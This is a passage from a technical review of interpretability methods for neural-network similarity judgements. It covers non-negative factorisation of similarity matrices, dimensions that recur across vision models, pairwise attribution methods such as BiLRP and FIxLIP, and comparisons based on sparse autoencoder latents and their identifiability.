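| CLIP | 1,854 | 40 | 88% | 0.94 |
| Macaque visual cortex | 1,854 | 78 | 98% | 0.91 |
| Human brain scans | 9,841 | 78 | 99% | 0.82 |

The dimensions for the brain scans fit best but are the least stable, while the two dimensions for the 92 images are almost perfectly stable but leave a third of the variance unexplained. A good fit therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether another run would find the same features.

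In the word association data, only 1.27 per cent of word pairs had a positive association. SRF found 268 dimensions, which predicted word ratings from separate experiments with correlations from 0.59 for familiarity to 0.84 for pleasantness. The dimensions thus contain information about meaning beyond the associations, although a different choice of axes might predict the ratings about as well.

SRF may also help researchers test whether a property such as animacy shapes a network's similarities. They usually correlate the whole similarity matrix with one based only on that property, but other properties and noise weaken this correlation. With SRF, they can instead test only the dimension that best matches the property. In simulations, this detected true properties at higher noise levels than the whole-matrix correlation did, especially properties that contributed little to the total similarity.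 But SRF had the correct number of dimensions in these simulations, and the similarities were sums of shared features plus noise, as the method assumes, so the advantage could be smaller with real data.

### Where distinctive features go

In SPoSE, VICE and SRF, each dimension adds the product of the two objects' weights to their similarity, so distinctive features add nothing. Suppose we add a third dimension, "has a bow", on which the violin has a weight of 5 and the guitar and lemon have a weight of 0. The three dot products don't change, so the probability that the lemon is the odd one out stays at 84 per cent. In Tversky's contrast model, the bow would lower the violin's similarity to both the guitar and the lemon.

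These methods can still find many of the features that distinguish two items. Feathers distinguish a robin from a bat, but the robin shares them with other birds, so the similarities among birds can reveal a feather dimension on which the robin has a high value and the bat has zero. The methods miss features that only one item in the set has. Under the pruning rule that Mahner and colleagues used with VICE, they also miss any feature with a reliable weight on fewer than five objects. If the set included only one bird, for example, the methods would miss feathers, so the choice of items partly determines which distinctive features they can find.

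SRF fits each item's similarity to itself, and a private feature would contribute to that value. But this is only one of the item's many similarities, and giving each item its own dimension would defeat the purpose of a short list of dimensions.

Distinctive features can also affect the table before anyone factors it. For representations with negative entries, Mahner and colleagues use a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which turns the distance between representations x and y into a similarity between 0 and 1:

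s(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²)

The bandwidth σ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. The robin and the bat differ on three features in the earlier coding, so their squared distance is 3. If 2σ² = 4, their similarity is 0.47. Adding a red breast to the robin raises the squared distance to 4 and lowers the similarity to 0.37, but leaves the dot product at 2.

SRF has no negative term for the red breast, so it can reproduce the lower similarity only by reducing what the robin and the bat appear to share. The kernel also gives every item a similarity of 1 with itself. If the weights reproduce this, every item's weight vector has length 1, and we can again describe the same result as either shared amounts or differences. The absence of penalties in SRF therefore comes from the method and is not evidence that distinctive features have no effect on a network's similarity judgements.

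### Dimensions that recur across vision models

If different networks organise images by the same dimensions, those dimensions are less likely to be accidents of one network's training. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) looked for such dimensions in 162 vision models. The models differ in design, training data and training task, and include VGG-16, CLIP and one untrained network. Each model processed 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of the 1,854 objects.

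The researchers computed RBF similarities from each model's next-to-last layer and factored each table of similarities into 50 non-negative dimensions. They fitted each model from five random starts and kept the run most similar to the others. They tried between 10 and 200 dimensions and report that the main results didn't depend on the number. The RBF bandwidth varied between models because they chose it to balance explained variance against agreement between runs.

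To compare two models, the researchers paired the models' dimensions one to one to maximise the total squared cosine similarity. The universality of a dimension is its average similarity to its partners in the other models. Because non-negative vectors always overlap somewhat, the researchers shuffled the images to estimate chance overlap, then rescaled the scores so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1.

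Across all 8,100 dimensions, universality ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Separate runs on the same model had a median agreement of only 0.84, so perfect agreement isn't a realistic target. The highest universality score is about 64 per cent of that median. The scores are averages across models, so they don't sort dimensions into those that recur and those that don't. A score of 0.5 could mean a perfect match in half the models or a partial match in all of them. The differences in score don't simply separate typical models from unusual ones, because 80 per cent of models had at least one dimension in the top quarter of scores and at least one in the bottom quarter.

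Online participants looked at the top 64 images for each of 1,059 representative dimensions. They found no clear pattern in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most universal. About 80 per cent of the most universal dimensions were semantic or a mixture of semantic and visual. These dimensions also tended to have similar values for different photographs of the same kind of object.

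Yet the recurring dimensions did not contribute more to the similarities. The drop in explained variance from removing a dimension was almost unrelated to its universality, with a correlation of 0.01. To explain why a particular model rates two photographs as similar, we would therefore often need dimensions that few other models have and that people can't name. Without them, the explanation could leave out much of the similarity score.

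#### What predicts recurrence

A model's average universality was almost unrelated to its size or its accuracy on ImageNet. Architecture type had no statistically significant effect among 64 models trained to classify the same images. Training set size also had no statistically significant effect in a comparison of six models trained on a smaller collection with six trained on a larger one.

The training task did matter in a set of 25 networks with the same architecture and training images. Those trained to recognise objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on geometric tasks or tasks such as removing noise, although all 25 scored low compared with the full collection. Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality. That seems right for size and accuracy, but several of the other comparisons are too small to rule out substantial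 effects. For example, in a group of ten models, those with contrastive training scored 1.76 standard deviations higher than the others, a large difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

Similarity to biological vision predicted universality much better. Models with more universal dimensions better predicted activity in macaque visual cortex (a correlation of 0.74) and human odd-one-out choices (0.76). Further training to match human similarity judgements raised universality in eight of nine models. The photographs show everyday objects, and most of the models were trained on tasks that people find useful, so the shared dimensions may partly reflect what engineers build vision models to do.

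### Stability, uniqueness and agreement

Neither stability nor agreement shows that dimensions are identifiable. Stability means that the same method finds the same dimensions in the same data when it starts from different random weights. Agreement concerns different systems, such as two networks or a network and people. The three studies, all with Florian Mahner as first author, measure stability and agreement more directly than identifiability.

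| Study | Stability | Identifiability | Agreement between systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 and people | 32 runs, from which the researchers kept the most reproducible | Not tested | Some dimensions match closely, most only partly |
| SRF | 30 runs, with agreement of 0.82 or higher | Tested only in simulations | No joint comparison of systems |
| 162 vision models | 5 runs for each setting | Assumed | Graded universality scores |

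Unstable results suggest that several solutions fit about equally well, or that the algorithm often stops too early. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that different starting weights can lead SRF to distinct solutions of similar quality. Stable results are weaker evidence that there is only one good solution. In the example with two equally sparse solutions, an algorithm that always started closer to one of them could find it every time. Stable results are also less surprising when the RBF bandwidth was chosen partly for its stability, as in the study of 162 models.

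In that study, Mahner and colleagues state that the dimensions are identifiable up to their order, which non-negativity alone doesn't guarantee. Uniqueness results for exact factorisations are also hard to apply here. The RBF similarity of two images is always above zero, so in an exact factorisation two images can't each have only one dimension if those dimensions differ. The RBF similarity table for thousands of distinct representations also has full rank, so 50 dimensions can only approximate it.

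A researcher can at least check the fitted weights for an obvious sign that the dimensions aren't unique. For every two dimensions, some item should have the first without the second, and another the second without the first. If every item with the first also has some of the second, rotating the two dimensions slightly changes the weights without making any negative, and all the similarities stay the same. As with features coded as present or absent, passing this pairwise check doesn't prove uniqueness.

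Agreement between networks can't replace such a check. Two networks with nearly identical similarity tables may yield the same dimensions simply because the same algorithm tends to reach the same solution. Two networks with the same table may also appear to differ if the fitting reaches different but equivalent solutions. Universality scores mix real differences between models with these errors.

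The best evidence that the axes matter comes from dividing each model's dimensions into a more universal and a less universal half. The more universal half predicted 42 per cent of human choices and the other half 37 per cent, with chance at 33 per cent. Predictions from all 50 dimensions can't provide this evidence, because rotating the axes leaves the cosine similarities between images unchanged. A useful control would be to rotate each model's dimensions at random, ignore the requirement that values be non-negative, and repeat the matching and division. If the gap between the halves disappeared, the original axes would have captured something that the similarities alone don't determine.

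## Attributing one similarity score to parts of the inputs

Factoring a similarity matrix requires the similarities among many items, but someone who asks why a search system matched one query with one document has only a single score to explain. Attribution methods divide this score among visible parts of the inputs, such as words or image patches. The parts are known, but there is still more than one way to divide the score among them.

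### Why the parts come in pairs

Attribution for a classifier usually gives each part of the input its own share of the output. In a similarity score, a word's contribution depends on what the other text contains. This is easiest to see when the embedding of x is a linear function Wx. The similarity of x and x′ is then

y = Σ (w_i · w_j) x_i x′_j

where w_i is column i of W and the sum runs over all pairs of a part i of x and a part j of x′. Every term contains one part from each input.

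Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, extended this to deep networks with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function from its value, slopes and curvatures at a reference point. Let y = φ(x) · φ(x′), and take zero as the reference for both inputs. If φ(0) = 0, the constant term φ(0) · φ(0) is zero. The first-order term for a part of x is also zero, because it multiplies a slope of φ by φ(0). This leaves a table with one entry for each pair:

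R_ij = x_i x′_j ∂²y/∂x_i∂x′_j

The entries add up exactly to y if φ(tx) = tφ(x) for every positive t, as in ReLU networks without added constants (biases). Eberle and colleagues call this baseline Hessian × Product, after the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. It takes three steps:

1. For each entry m of the embedding, compute the slope of φ_m with respect to each part of x, and multiply it by the part's value. The result is the part's contribution to entry m.
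2. Do the same for x′.
3. For each pair of parts, multiply their contributions to entry m and add up the products over all m.

Part i of x thus contributes a vector u_i to the first embedding, part j of x′ contributes a vector v_j to the second, and the table's entry for that pair of parts is the dot product u_i · v_j.

### BiLRP

Slopes in deep networks are noisy, so Eberle and colleagues proposed BiLRP, which replaces them with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the value of one embedding entry and passes it back through the network. At each layer, neuron k divides its relevance R_k among the neurons j below it:

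R_j = Σ_k [a_j ρ(w_jk) / Σ_i a_i ρ(w_ik)] R_k, where ρ(w) = w + γ max(w, 0)

Here a_j is the activation of neuron j and w_jk is its weight to neuron k. BiLRP does this for every embedding entry and both inputs, then combines the results as in step 3 above. With γ = 0, it gives the same table as Hessian × Product. A larger γ favours positive weights, which reduces negative contributions. For any γ, the table's entries add up to the similarity score if the network has no biases.

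To test the method, Eberle and colleagues trained a network to count the matching positions in two sequences of six digits, so that they could compare each attribution with the true matches. Hessian × Product found most of the pattern but added spurious negative entries. BiLRP with γ = 0.09 reduced these and came closest to the true matches. Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, ran a similar test in which a language model had to match nouns. The attributions' average cosine similarity to the true matches was 0.81 for BiLRP and 0.62 for Hessian × Product.

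When applied to VGG-16, BiLRP matched the eyes of two birds, but it also matched a horse's muzzle with a sheep's head. In one pair of photographs that each showed a large animal, most of the similarity came from a small white calf. For face photographs, attributions at the last layer before the classifier concentrated on the eyes or nose, while those at a middle layer covered more of the face. This suggested that the last layer had lost information needed to tell people apart. The researchers checked this without attributions by training simple classifiers on each layer. In one collection, these identified 62 per cent of faces from the middle layer but only 19 per cent from the last one.

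### References other than zero

A text has no obvious zero. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, used a sequence of padding tokens, the blanks that fill up short texts, as the reference r. For texts a and b with similarity f(a,b), they divide up the quantity

f(a,b) − f(r,b) − f(a,r) + f(r,r)

Their method moves each input in a straight line from the reference to its actual value and averages the slopes of the embedding along the way. These averages are called integrated Jacobians. Multiplying them by the change in each part gives the contributions u_i and v_j, whose dot products again form the table.

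The table adds up to f(a,b) only if the three terms with r cancel or vanish. Möller and colleagues ensured this by subtracting the reference's embedding from all embeddings and retraining the model, so the exact attribution explains a slightly different model from the one people use. After this change, the best model's rank correlation with a benchmark's similarity labels fell from 0.876 to 0.859.

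Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, left the models unchanged and assumed that the reference terms are close to zero, which can be checked by computing them. The assumption fails for f(r,r) when a single encoder compares two texts by cosine similarity with the same reference for both, because f(r,r) is then 1.

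The tables can also be hard to summarise. In 1,000 sentence pairs, Möller and colleagues found that the largest 5 per cent of entries summed to an average of 77 per cent of the score, with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. Bringing this deviation below 5 points required at least 78 per cent of the entries. A diagram that highlights a few word pairs may therefore explain the score poorly.

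### Different tables with the same total

Suppose an embedding has a single entry, φ(x) = max(0, 3x₁ − x₂), and we compare the input (1, 1) with an identical copy. Both embeddings are 2, so the score is 4. The table gives three ways to divide it.

| Parts | Reference (0, 0), γ = 0 | BiLRP, γ = 1 | Reference (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 9 | 5.76 | 4 |
| 1 and 2 | −3 | −0.96 | 0 |
| 2 and 1 | −3 | −0.96 | 0 |
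| 2 and 2 | 1 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With a zero reference, part 1 contributes 3 to each embedding and part 2 contributes −1. Setting γ = 1 doubles the positive weight, and after rescaling to a total of 2, the contributions are 2.4 and −0.4. The reference (0, 1) also has an embedding of zero, but it already contains part 2, so integrated Jacobians attribute everything to part 1. Part 2 therefore either lowers the similarity or has no effect on it, depending on the column.

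BiLRP can also give different tables for networks that compute the same function. If the layer below holds two copies of x₁, we can write 3x₁ as 4x₁ − x₁ without changing any output. With γ = 1, the contribution of part 2 then changes from −0.4 to −0.33. This weakens the digit test slightly, because Eberle and colleagues assumed that a network that computes the same function as the counting rule must have the same explanation.

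Researchers often justify an attribution by showing that it satisfies axioms, which are properties it should have. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) introduced Integrated Hessians, which measures how much one part of the input changes the importance of another. The method satisfies completeness, meaning its entries add up to the change in output from the reference, and symmetry, meaning the order of a pair doesn't matter.

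Methods that satisfy these axioms can still disagree. For example, suppose the similarity is the product of two numbers, x = 2 and x′ = 2, with zero as the reference. Integrated Jacobians assign the whole score of 4 to the pair. If we treat the two numbers as one input, Integrated Hessians assigns 2 to the pair (1 for each order) and 1 to each number alone. Both answers are complete and symmetric. They differ because Integrated Hessians moves the two numbers away from zero together, while integrated Jacobians move them separately.

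### What the signs mean

An entry is positive when two parts push their embeddings in similar directions and negative when they push in opposing directions. The parts behind a positive entry don't have to raise the score. In the first column of the table, for example, the entry for part 2 of both inputs is +1, although part 2 makes both embeddings smaller.

A negative entry isn't a distinctive feature in Tversky's sense either, because it involves a part of each object. When we compare the robin with the bat by dot product, the table's row for the robin's red breast contains only zeros. The red breast lowers the cosine, but that effect can appear in a table of pairs only in entries that link the robin with parts of the bat.

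The attributions also depend on the layer. Möller and colleagues found that 38 per cent of entries were negative when they attributed scores to the eleventh layer of a sentence encoder, but only about 5 per cent for the output layer.

Moeller and colleagues tested CLIP on photographs that contain two objects of different kinds. The entries between an object's name and its own region summed to a positive number in 97.1 per cent of cases, and those between its name and the other object's region summed to a negative number in 65.6 per cent. They concluded that CLIP can penalise mismatches. They also replaced an object in the caption with a plausible but wrong one. In 100 hand-annotated pairs, the similarity fell in 95.2 per cent of cases, as did the attribution to the object's region. In a larger, automatically generated set, the similarity fell in 89.1 per cent of cases and the attribution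 in 74.1 per cent. These results show that a wrong word scores lower than the right one, but they don't establish that the negative sign itself has a meaning, because a smaller positive entry would also lower the score.

Others discard negative entries as unreliable. Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, used CLIP attributions to predict where people look while they listen to a sentence. People who hear "the boy will eat" tend to look at a cake before anyone mentions it. All four CLIP models that Shankar and colleagues tested reproduced this preference on 18 scenes from the original human experiment. Setting negative entries to zero worked best of the normalisation methods they tried. This result supports using positive entries as a rough map of relevance, but provides little evidence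 about the negative ones.

### Testing attributions

One common test checks whether the attribution for a word falls on the right object. For OpenAI's CLIP on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, Moeller and colleagues found that the patch with the highest attribution was inside the object's bounding box in 79.0 per cent of cases, compared with 54.6 per cent for the best rival method. But if a network recognises a racket partly from the tennis court, a correct attribution should extend beyond the racket's box and would score lower on this test.

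Deletion tests don't depend on human expectations. They remove the parts with the highest attributions first and measure how quickly the score falls. But they also need a replacement for the missing parts. In the example with two parts, setting part 2 of one input to 0 raises the score from 4 to 6, which matches the first column, where the entries for part 2 add up to −2. Replacing part 2 with its value in the reference (0, 1) leaves the score unchanged, which matches the last column. The test can still expose errors. Setting part 1 to 0 lowers the score by 4, but the entries for part 1 in the first column add up to 6.

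Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, build the explanation itself from deletions. Their method, FIxLIP, hides random sets of patches and words, computes the similarity of what remains, and fits the formula

score ≈ e₀ + Σ e_i + Σ e_ij

to the results. The sums run over the visible parts and the pairs of visible parts, including pairs within the image or within the text. FIxLIP has terms for single parts because a fully hidden input rarely has an embedding of zero. Suppose the hidden image has the embedding c and the hidden text d, and that each visible patch adds u_i and each visible word adds v_j. Their dot product is

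c · d + Σ u_i · d + Σ c · v_j + Σ u_i · v_j

The two middle sums are the single-part terms, and they disappear if c and d are zero.

FIxLIP keeps each part of the inputs visible with probability p, which the researcher chooses. The method satisfies three standard axioms for every p, so they don't determine which value to use: linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom, which concerns parts that have no effect in combination with others. In deletion tests, p = 0.7 did better when up to half of the input was missing, and p = 0.3 did better when more was missing.

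The ranking of methods also depends on the test. Baniecki and colleagues combined four images of different objects and checked whether each word had positive entries with its own object and negative ones with the rest. The method of Moeller and colleagues scored 0.92, FIxLIP with p = 0.7 scored 0.85, and Grad-ECLIP, which scores parts singly, scored 0.28, barely above the 0.25 expected by chance. In the deletion tests, however, FIxLIP did better than the method of Moeller and colleagues. Baniecki and colleagues think the latter did worse because it leaves out single parts and pairs within an input. FIxLIP also has an advantage in the deletion tests because they resemble the procedure it uses to fit its explanation. The tests are strong evidence for using pairs, but they don't show which table of pairs is right.

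An attribution can still help find errors. In one example, the strongest pair FIxLIP found was the word "doll" and an image patch containing the word "dollar".

### Scores that are built from readable parts

Researchers can also build a model whose scores are easier to split into parts, rather than explain a finished one. Besides the embeddings with blocks for separate aspects of meaning mentioned earlier, Opitz and colleagues describe embeddings whose individual entries have assigned meanings. In one approach, a language model answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it is about sports, and each answer becomes an entry. If yes is 1 and no is 0, the dot product of two embeddings is the number of questions answered yes for both texts. The choice of questions fixes the axes, but questions that suit every kind of text are hard to find, and these embeddings don't yet seem to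 perform as well as ordinary ones.

Set-based methods keep a separate vector for each token. ColBERT, a search model, finds the document token most similar to each query token and adds up these similarities. If the first of two query tokens has similarities of 0.9 and 0.2 with a document's two tokens, and the second has similarities of 0.1 and 0.4, the score is 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3. Material that only the document contains can't lower this score. BERTScore, a related measure for evaluating translations, matches tokens in both directions, so unmatched tokens in either text can lower its score.

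These sums are exact because they define the score. But by the last layer, a token's vector also contains information from the surrounding words, so a match between two vectors isn't necessarily a match between two words. Attributing the score to earlier layers reduces this problem but requires two backward passes through the network for every entry of the embedding.

Opitz and colleagues conclude that none of these methods gives the true and unique explanation of a score, and suggest treating them as independent pieces of evidence. BiLRP and integrated Jacobians aren't very independent, since both multiply the contributions of parts to the same embeddings. Behavioural tests provide more independent evidence. For example, several studies suggest that text similarity models are not sensitive enough to negation. Weller and colleagues tested this without attribution, by having search models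 rank documents that differed only in a negation. Most did no better than a random ranking.

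## Comparing inputs by their sparse autoencoder features

Attribution methods divide a similarity score among words or image patches, which may not match anything the network represents. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead rewrite the network's representation as a short list of latents from a large learned dictionary. Two inputs share some latents, and each has some of its own, so we can compare them much as Tversky compared countries. This comparison is informative only if the latents behave like features and another SAE would find roughly the same ones.

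### From a representation to an active set

An SAE has an encoder, which computes an amount z_k for each latent k, and a decoder, which adds up the latents' vectors d_k in those amounts:

z = τ(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

The function τ sets negative or small amounts to zero. Training adjusts W, b, c and the vectors d_k to bring x̂ close to the representation x while keeping most amounts at zero. The active set S(x) contains the latents with amounts above zero. The dictionary usually has many more latents than x has entries, but only a few dozen may be active for a given word.

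The Jaccard overlap of two inputs is the number of latents active in both, divided by the number active in at least one:

J(x,y) = |S(x) ∩ S(y)| / |S(x) ∪ S(y)|

This is Tversky's ratio model with α = β = 1 and the same measure for every latent. If each feature of the robin and the bat had its own latent, their overlap would be 2/5, as before. Unlike the dot products in SPoSE and SRF, the overlap falls when one input has a latent that the other lacks.

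Counting latents also has drawbacks. A barely active latent counts as much as one that dominates the representation, and the overlap depends on how many latents the SAE uses for a feature. If the SAE used three latents for wings instead of one, the robin and the bat would share four latents out of seven, and their overlap would rise from 0.40 to 0.57.

Top-k SAEs keep only the k largest latent activations for each input. If two inputs share s active latents, their overlap is s/(2k − s), which depends only on s. Every input has the same number of active latents, so all inputs are equally salient by this count, and ranking pairs by most shared latents gives the same order as ranking them by fewest distinctive latents. The sets of active latents also can't grow, so if "shovel" already uses all k places, "yellow shovel" can gain a latent only by losing another.

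### Sets that combine by union

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested whether active sets behave like sets of features. If they do, the active set for two features together should be the union of the sets for each feature alone.

They first built artificial representations by adding up known feature directions, using up to 100 nearly perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions and including each feature with probability 0.2. After training SAEs on these sums, they compared the set of latents for each pair of features with the expected union. The Jaccard overlap was mostly between 0.8 and 1. Narrow SAEs did worse, mainly because expected latents were missing. Unexpected latents seldom appeared.

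In a larger version with 1,000 dimensions and up to 5,000 features, the sets matched poorly when the SAE had far fewer latents than features. The match improved sharply as the two numbers got closer. When Bolik and colleagues took the feature directions from a real SAE's dictionary, some very narrow SAEs also scored well. They suspect that many inputs activated the same few latents, so passing the test doesn't prove that each latent matches a feature.

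These simulations show that union is possible under favourable conditions, where features are independent and combine by addition, as SAEs assume. Bolik and colleagues built a browser for natural text that groups 30,000 short snippets by how many latents their words share. One group contained reports of political conferences, and another encyclopedia entries that list the meanings of a name. These examples are easy to interpret, but the browser doesn't measure how often people would agree with the groups.

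### Categories and typical members

The next tests used classic data from psychology, in which people had sorted words into categories and rated how typical each member was. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues had found that language models broadly reproduce human categories but not the typicality ratings. Bolik and colleagues asked whether active sets would do better than cosine similarity. They put each word into the sentence "This is a …" and used only the representations at that word's tokens. If a word had several tokens, they combined their active sets.

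They grouped the words by similarity into as many clusters as there were human categories. They then scored how well the clusters matched those categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. The table gives each method's score at its best layer, as a range where they tested several SAEs on one model.

| Language model | Cosine similarity | Jaccard overlap |
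|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.471 | 0.379–0.463 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.438 | 0.367–0.466 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.397 | 0.271–0.444 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.304 | 0.217–0.218 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.429 | 0.295–0.297 |

On Gemma 3 270M, the small Google model at the centre of the study, no SAE beat cosine similarity. On the larger Gemma models, a few SAEs beat it by small margins, but most of the others did worse.

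To test typicality, they ranked the members of each category by similarity to the category's name. These rankings were almost uncorrelated with human ratings in most categories. Cosine similarity did about as badly, so the failure isn't specific to SAEs. The failure may come partly from the test, since a robin could be a typical bird because it resembles other birds, even if the word "robin" isn't especially similar to the word "bird". Comparing the members of each category with one another would test this.

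The overlap scores correlated positively, but far from perfectly, with the cosine similarities from the same layer. For explaining a network's similarity judgements, this agreement matters more than agreement with people. The poor match with human ratings is mainly evidence against the hope that readable latents would make a network's comparisons more like people's.

### Adding an adjective

A shovel doesn't stop being a shovel because it is yellow. If active sets work like lists of properties, "yellow shovel" should keep the latents of "shovel" and add some for "yellow". Bolik and colleagues tested this with 200 nouns, adding up to five compatible adjectives to each, such as words for colour, size or condition. They always looked at the noun's tokens and calculated the share of its original latents that had disappeared:

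lost-latent rate = |S(noun alone) − S(noun with adjectives)| / |S(noun alone)|

The rate was typically between 20 and 60 per cent. It was lowest in the early layers and often rose with depth, levelling off at around 50 per cent for a single adjective. Using five adjectives instead of one raised it by about 20 percentage points, but the first adjective usually had the largest effect.

Losses of this size greatly reduce overlap. Suppose "shovel" has 100 active latents, and adding "yellow" removes 40 and introduces 40 others. The two phrases then share 60 of 140 latents, an overlap of 0.43. If "yellow" had introduced the 40 new latents without removing any, the overlap would have been 0.71.

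Bolik and colleagues considered several explanations for the losses:

- The latent may have done its work earlier. When they applied the same SAE to earlier layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60 per cent of the latents lost in the middle layers had been active there, usually on the noun itself. The share was lower for losses in early and late layers.
- The latent may have dropped just below the threshold for being active. On the noun, about 80 per cent of the lost latents that had been active earlier were close to zero, and few were strongly negative. In Mistral-7B, by contrast, nearly all were negative.
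- Latents may interfere because their directions overlap. Adding random latent directions to the noun's representation removed similar numbers of latents in some layers, but it didn't reproduce the rise in losses with depth.
- A specific latent may replace a general one, which researchers call feature absorption. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries so that the smallest ones keep general latents, should reduce this. They showed much the same losses as other types.

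The evidence against absorption is weaker than it looks because the Matryoshka SAEs were all on Gemma models and the other types were on different models, so the comparison changes the language model as well as the type of SAE. Bolik and colleagues also found that automatic descriptions fitted lost latents slightly less well than surviving ones, but the two groups overlapped heavily. They conclude that no single mechanism explains why latents are lost.

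Part of the loss may have little to do with the adjective's meaning. The extra word moves the noun to a later position, and the representation at the noun also has to help predict what comes next. A control sentence such as "This is also a shovel" would show how many latents disappear when the description stays the same. GPT-2's SAEs are top-k, so some of their losses are unavoidable.

### When a sparse code is unique

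So far we have taken the dictionary as given, but a different one might describe the same representations equally well. This is the SAE version of the rotation problem. Equal outputs still allow features to be blended, and Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, propose sparse coding as the way to undo this blending. Sparsity would then help make the features uniquely recoverable, as non-negativity and pure items do in matrix factorisation.

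The classical condition for a unique sparse code uses the spark of a dictionary, which is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of latent vectors. If the spark is greater than 2m, every representation has at most one code with m or fewer active latents. To see why, suppose two such codes z and z′ give the same representation. Then D(z − z′) = 0, where D is the matrix of latent vectors. The difference z − z′ involves at most 2m latents, so if it weren't zero, those latent vectors would be linearly dependent, contradicting the condition that the spark is greater than 2m.

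Take three latents in a plane, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Any two are independent, but all three together are not, so the spark is 3. Codes with one active latent are unique because 3 is greater than 2. Codes with two needn't be, as this representation shows:

(3, 4) = 5d₃ = 3d₁ + 4d₂

Even with the same dictionary, the overlap between (3, 4) and (3, 0) depends on how we code (3, 4). We code (3, 0) using latent 1 alone. If we code (3, 4) as 5d₃, the two inputs share no latents and their overlap is 0. If we code it as 3d₁ + 4d₂, they share latent 1 and their overlap is 1/2.

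Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well and still activate different latents, even when both encoders are continuous. A perfectly reproducible dictionary therefore doesn't guarantee reproducible active sets.

For an SAE with 40 active latents, the spark condition requires every group of 80 latents to be linearly independent. This is possible for representations with 768 entries, but computing the spark of a large dictionary is intractable. A single pair of exactly opposite latents would violate the condition, and according to Nelson and colleagues, SAE dictionaries often contain nearly opposite pairs.

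### Features that occur together

The spark condition makes the code unique once we know the dictionary. Learning the dictionary from data also requires the features to vary separately. If wings and flight always occur together in equal amounts, each input contains some multiple of w + v, where w and v are the two features' vectors. A single latent in the direction w + v then reconstructs the data exactly and keeps fewer latents active than two separate ones would, so a preference for sparse codes favours the single latent.

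Sparsity can also favour the wrong account when one feature implies another. In the earlier example, one account described the cat and the dog using the features "cat" and "mammal", and another used "cat" and "other mammal". Both reconstruct the animals perfectly, but the second is sparser because the cat activates one latent instead of two. An SAE that learned the second account would have absorbed "mammal" into "cat", and the overlap between the two animals would fall from 1/2 to 0.

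Mueller and colleagues note that no method can separate two completely correlated concepts without further assumptions, although in theory a few exceptions to the correlation can be enough. They made two concepts, such as positive sentiment and the subject of science, occur together more and more often in artificial sentences, and measured how well the best single latent tracked each concept. One type of SAE performed steadily up to a correlation of 0.5 and then got worse. Another type, which learns from the differences between pairs of sentences, performed steadily even at a correlation of 1. The pairs provide information about which concepts changed, and ordinary reconstruction doesn't use that information.

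### Training the same autoencoder twice

Researchers can measure reproducibility by training an SAE several times with different random seeds, much like the proposed retraining test for Tversky layers. Nelson and colleagues cite two studies on this from 2025. Song and colleagues argued that top-k SAEs learn fairly stable dictionaries, while Paulo and Belrose found that retrained SAEs can code the same data very differently. Both can be right, because retrained SAEs can learn similar dictionaries and still assign different codes to the same input.

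Nelson and colleagues trained top-k sparse autoencoders with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active at a time, on the language model Pythia-160M. They then paired the latents of two runs one to one. Paired latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but the sets active for the same input had an average overlap of only 0.40, which corresponds to about 23 matching latents out of 40. On the vision model DINOv2, the corresponding figures were 0.84 and 0.52.

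One-to-one matching may make the runs look more different than they are. If one run splits a latent that the other keeps whole, only one of the halves can count as a match. The measurements also compare one input across two runs rather than two inputs within each run. Two SAEs might both give a violin a higher similarity score with a guitar than with a lemon, but because of different latents. The score would then be stable even though its explanation changed, so researchers should report the stability of each separately.

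### Ordered and identifiable autoencoders

One proposed remedy puts the latents in a fixed order. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, train an SAE to reconstruct the data from its first latent alone, from its first two, and so on. Early latents therefore have to be useful without the later ones. Matryoshka SAEs apply the same idea to a few groups of latents, but don't fix the order within each group.

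In a simulation with 100 known features in 80 dimensions, the ordered SAE's latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the true features, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary SAE. Its latents were also more similar between runs (0.66, compared with 0.57). On the language model Gemma-2 2B, separate runs of the ordered SAE put matching latents in a similar order, with a rank correlation of almost 0.8. But its latents were less similar between runs, on average, than those of Matryoshka SAEs. Only the first one to two thousand of its 4,096 latents were more stable than those of the Matryoshka SAE with randomly chosen groups.

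Reordering latents leaves every overlap between inputs unchanged, so ordering alone doesn't help us compare them. The stable early latents could help, for instance if we compared inputs by those alone. Wang and colleagues also prove that their method recovers the true dictionary under the spark condition, but the proof assumes that this condition makes the dictionary unique. That assumption fails if two features always occur together.

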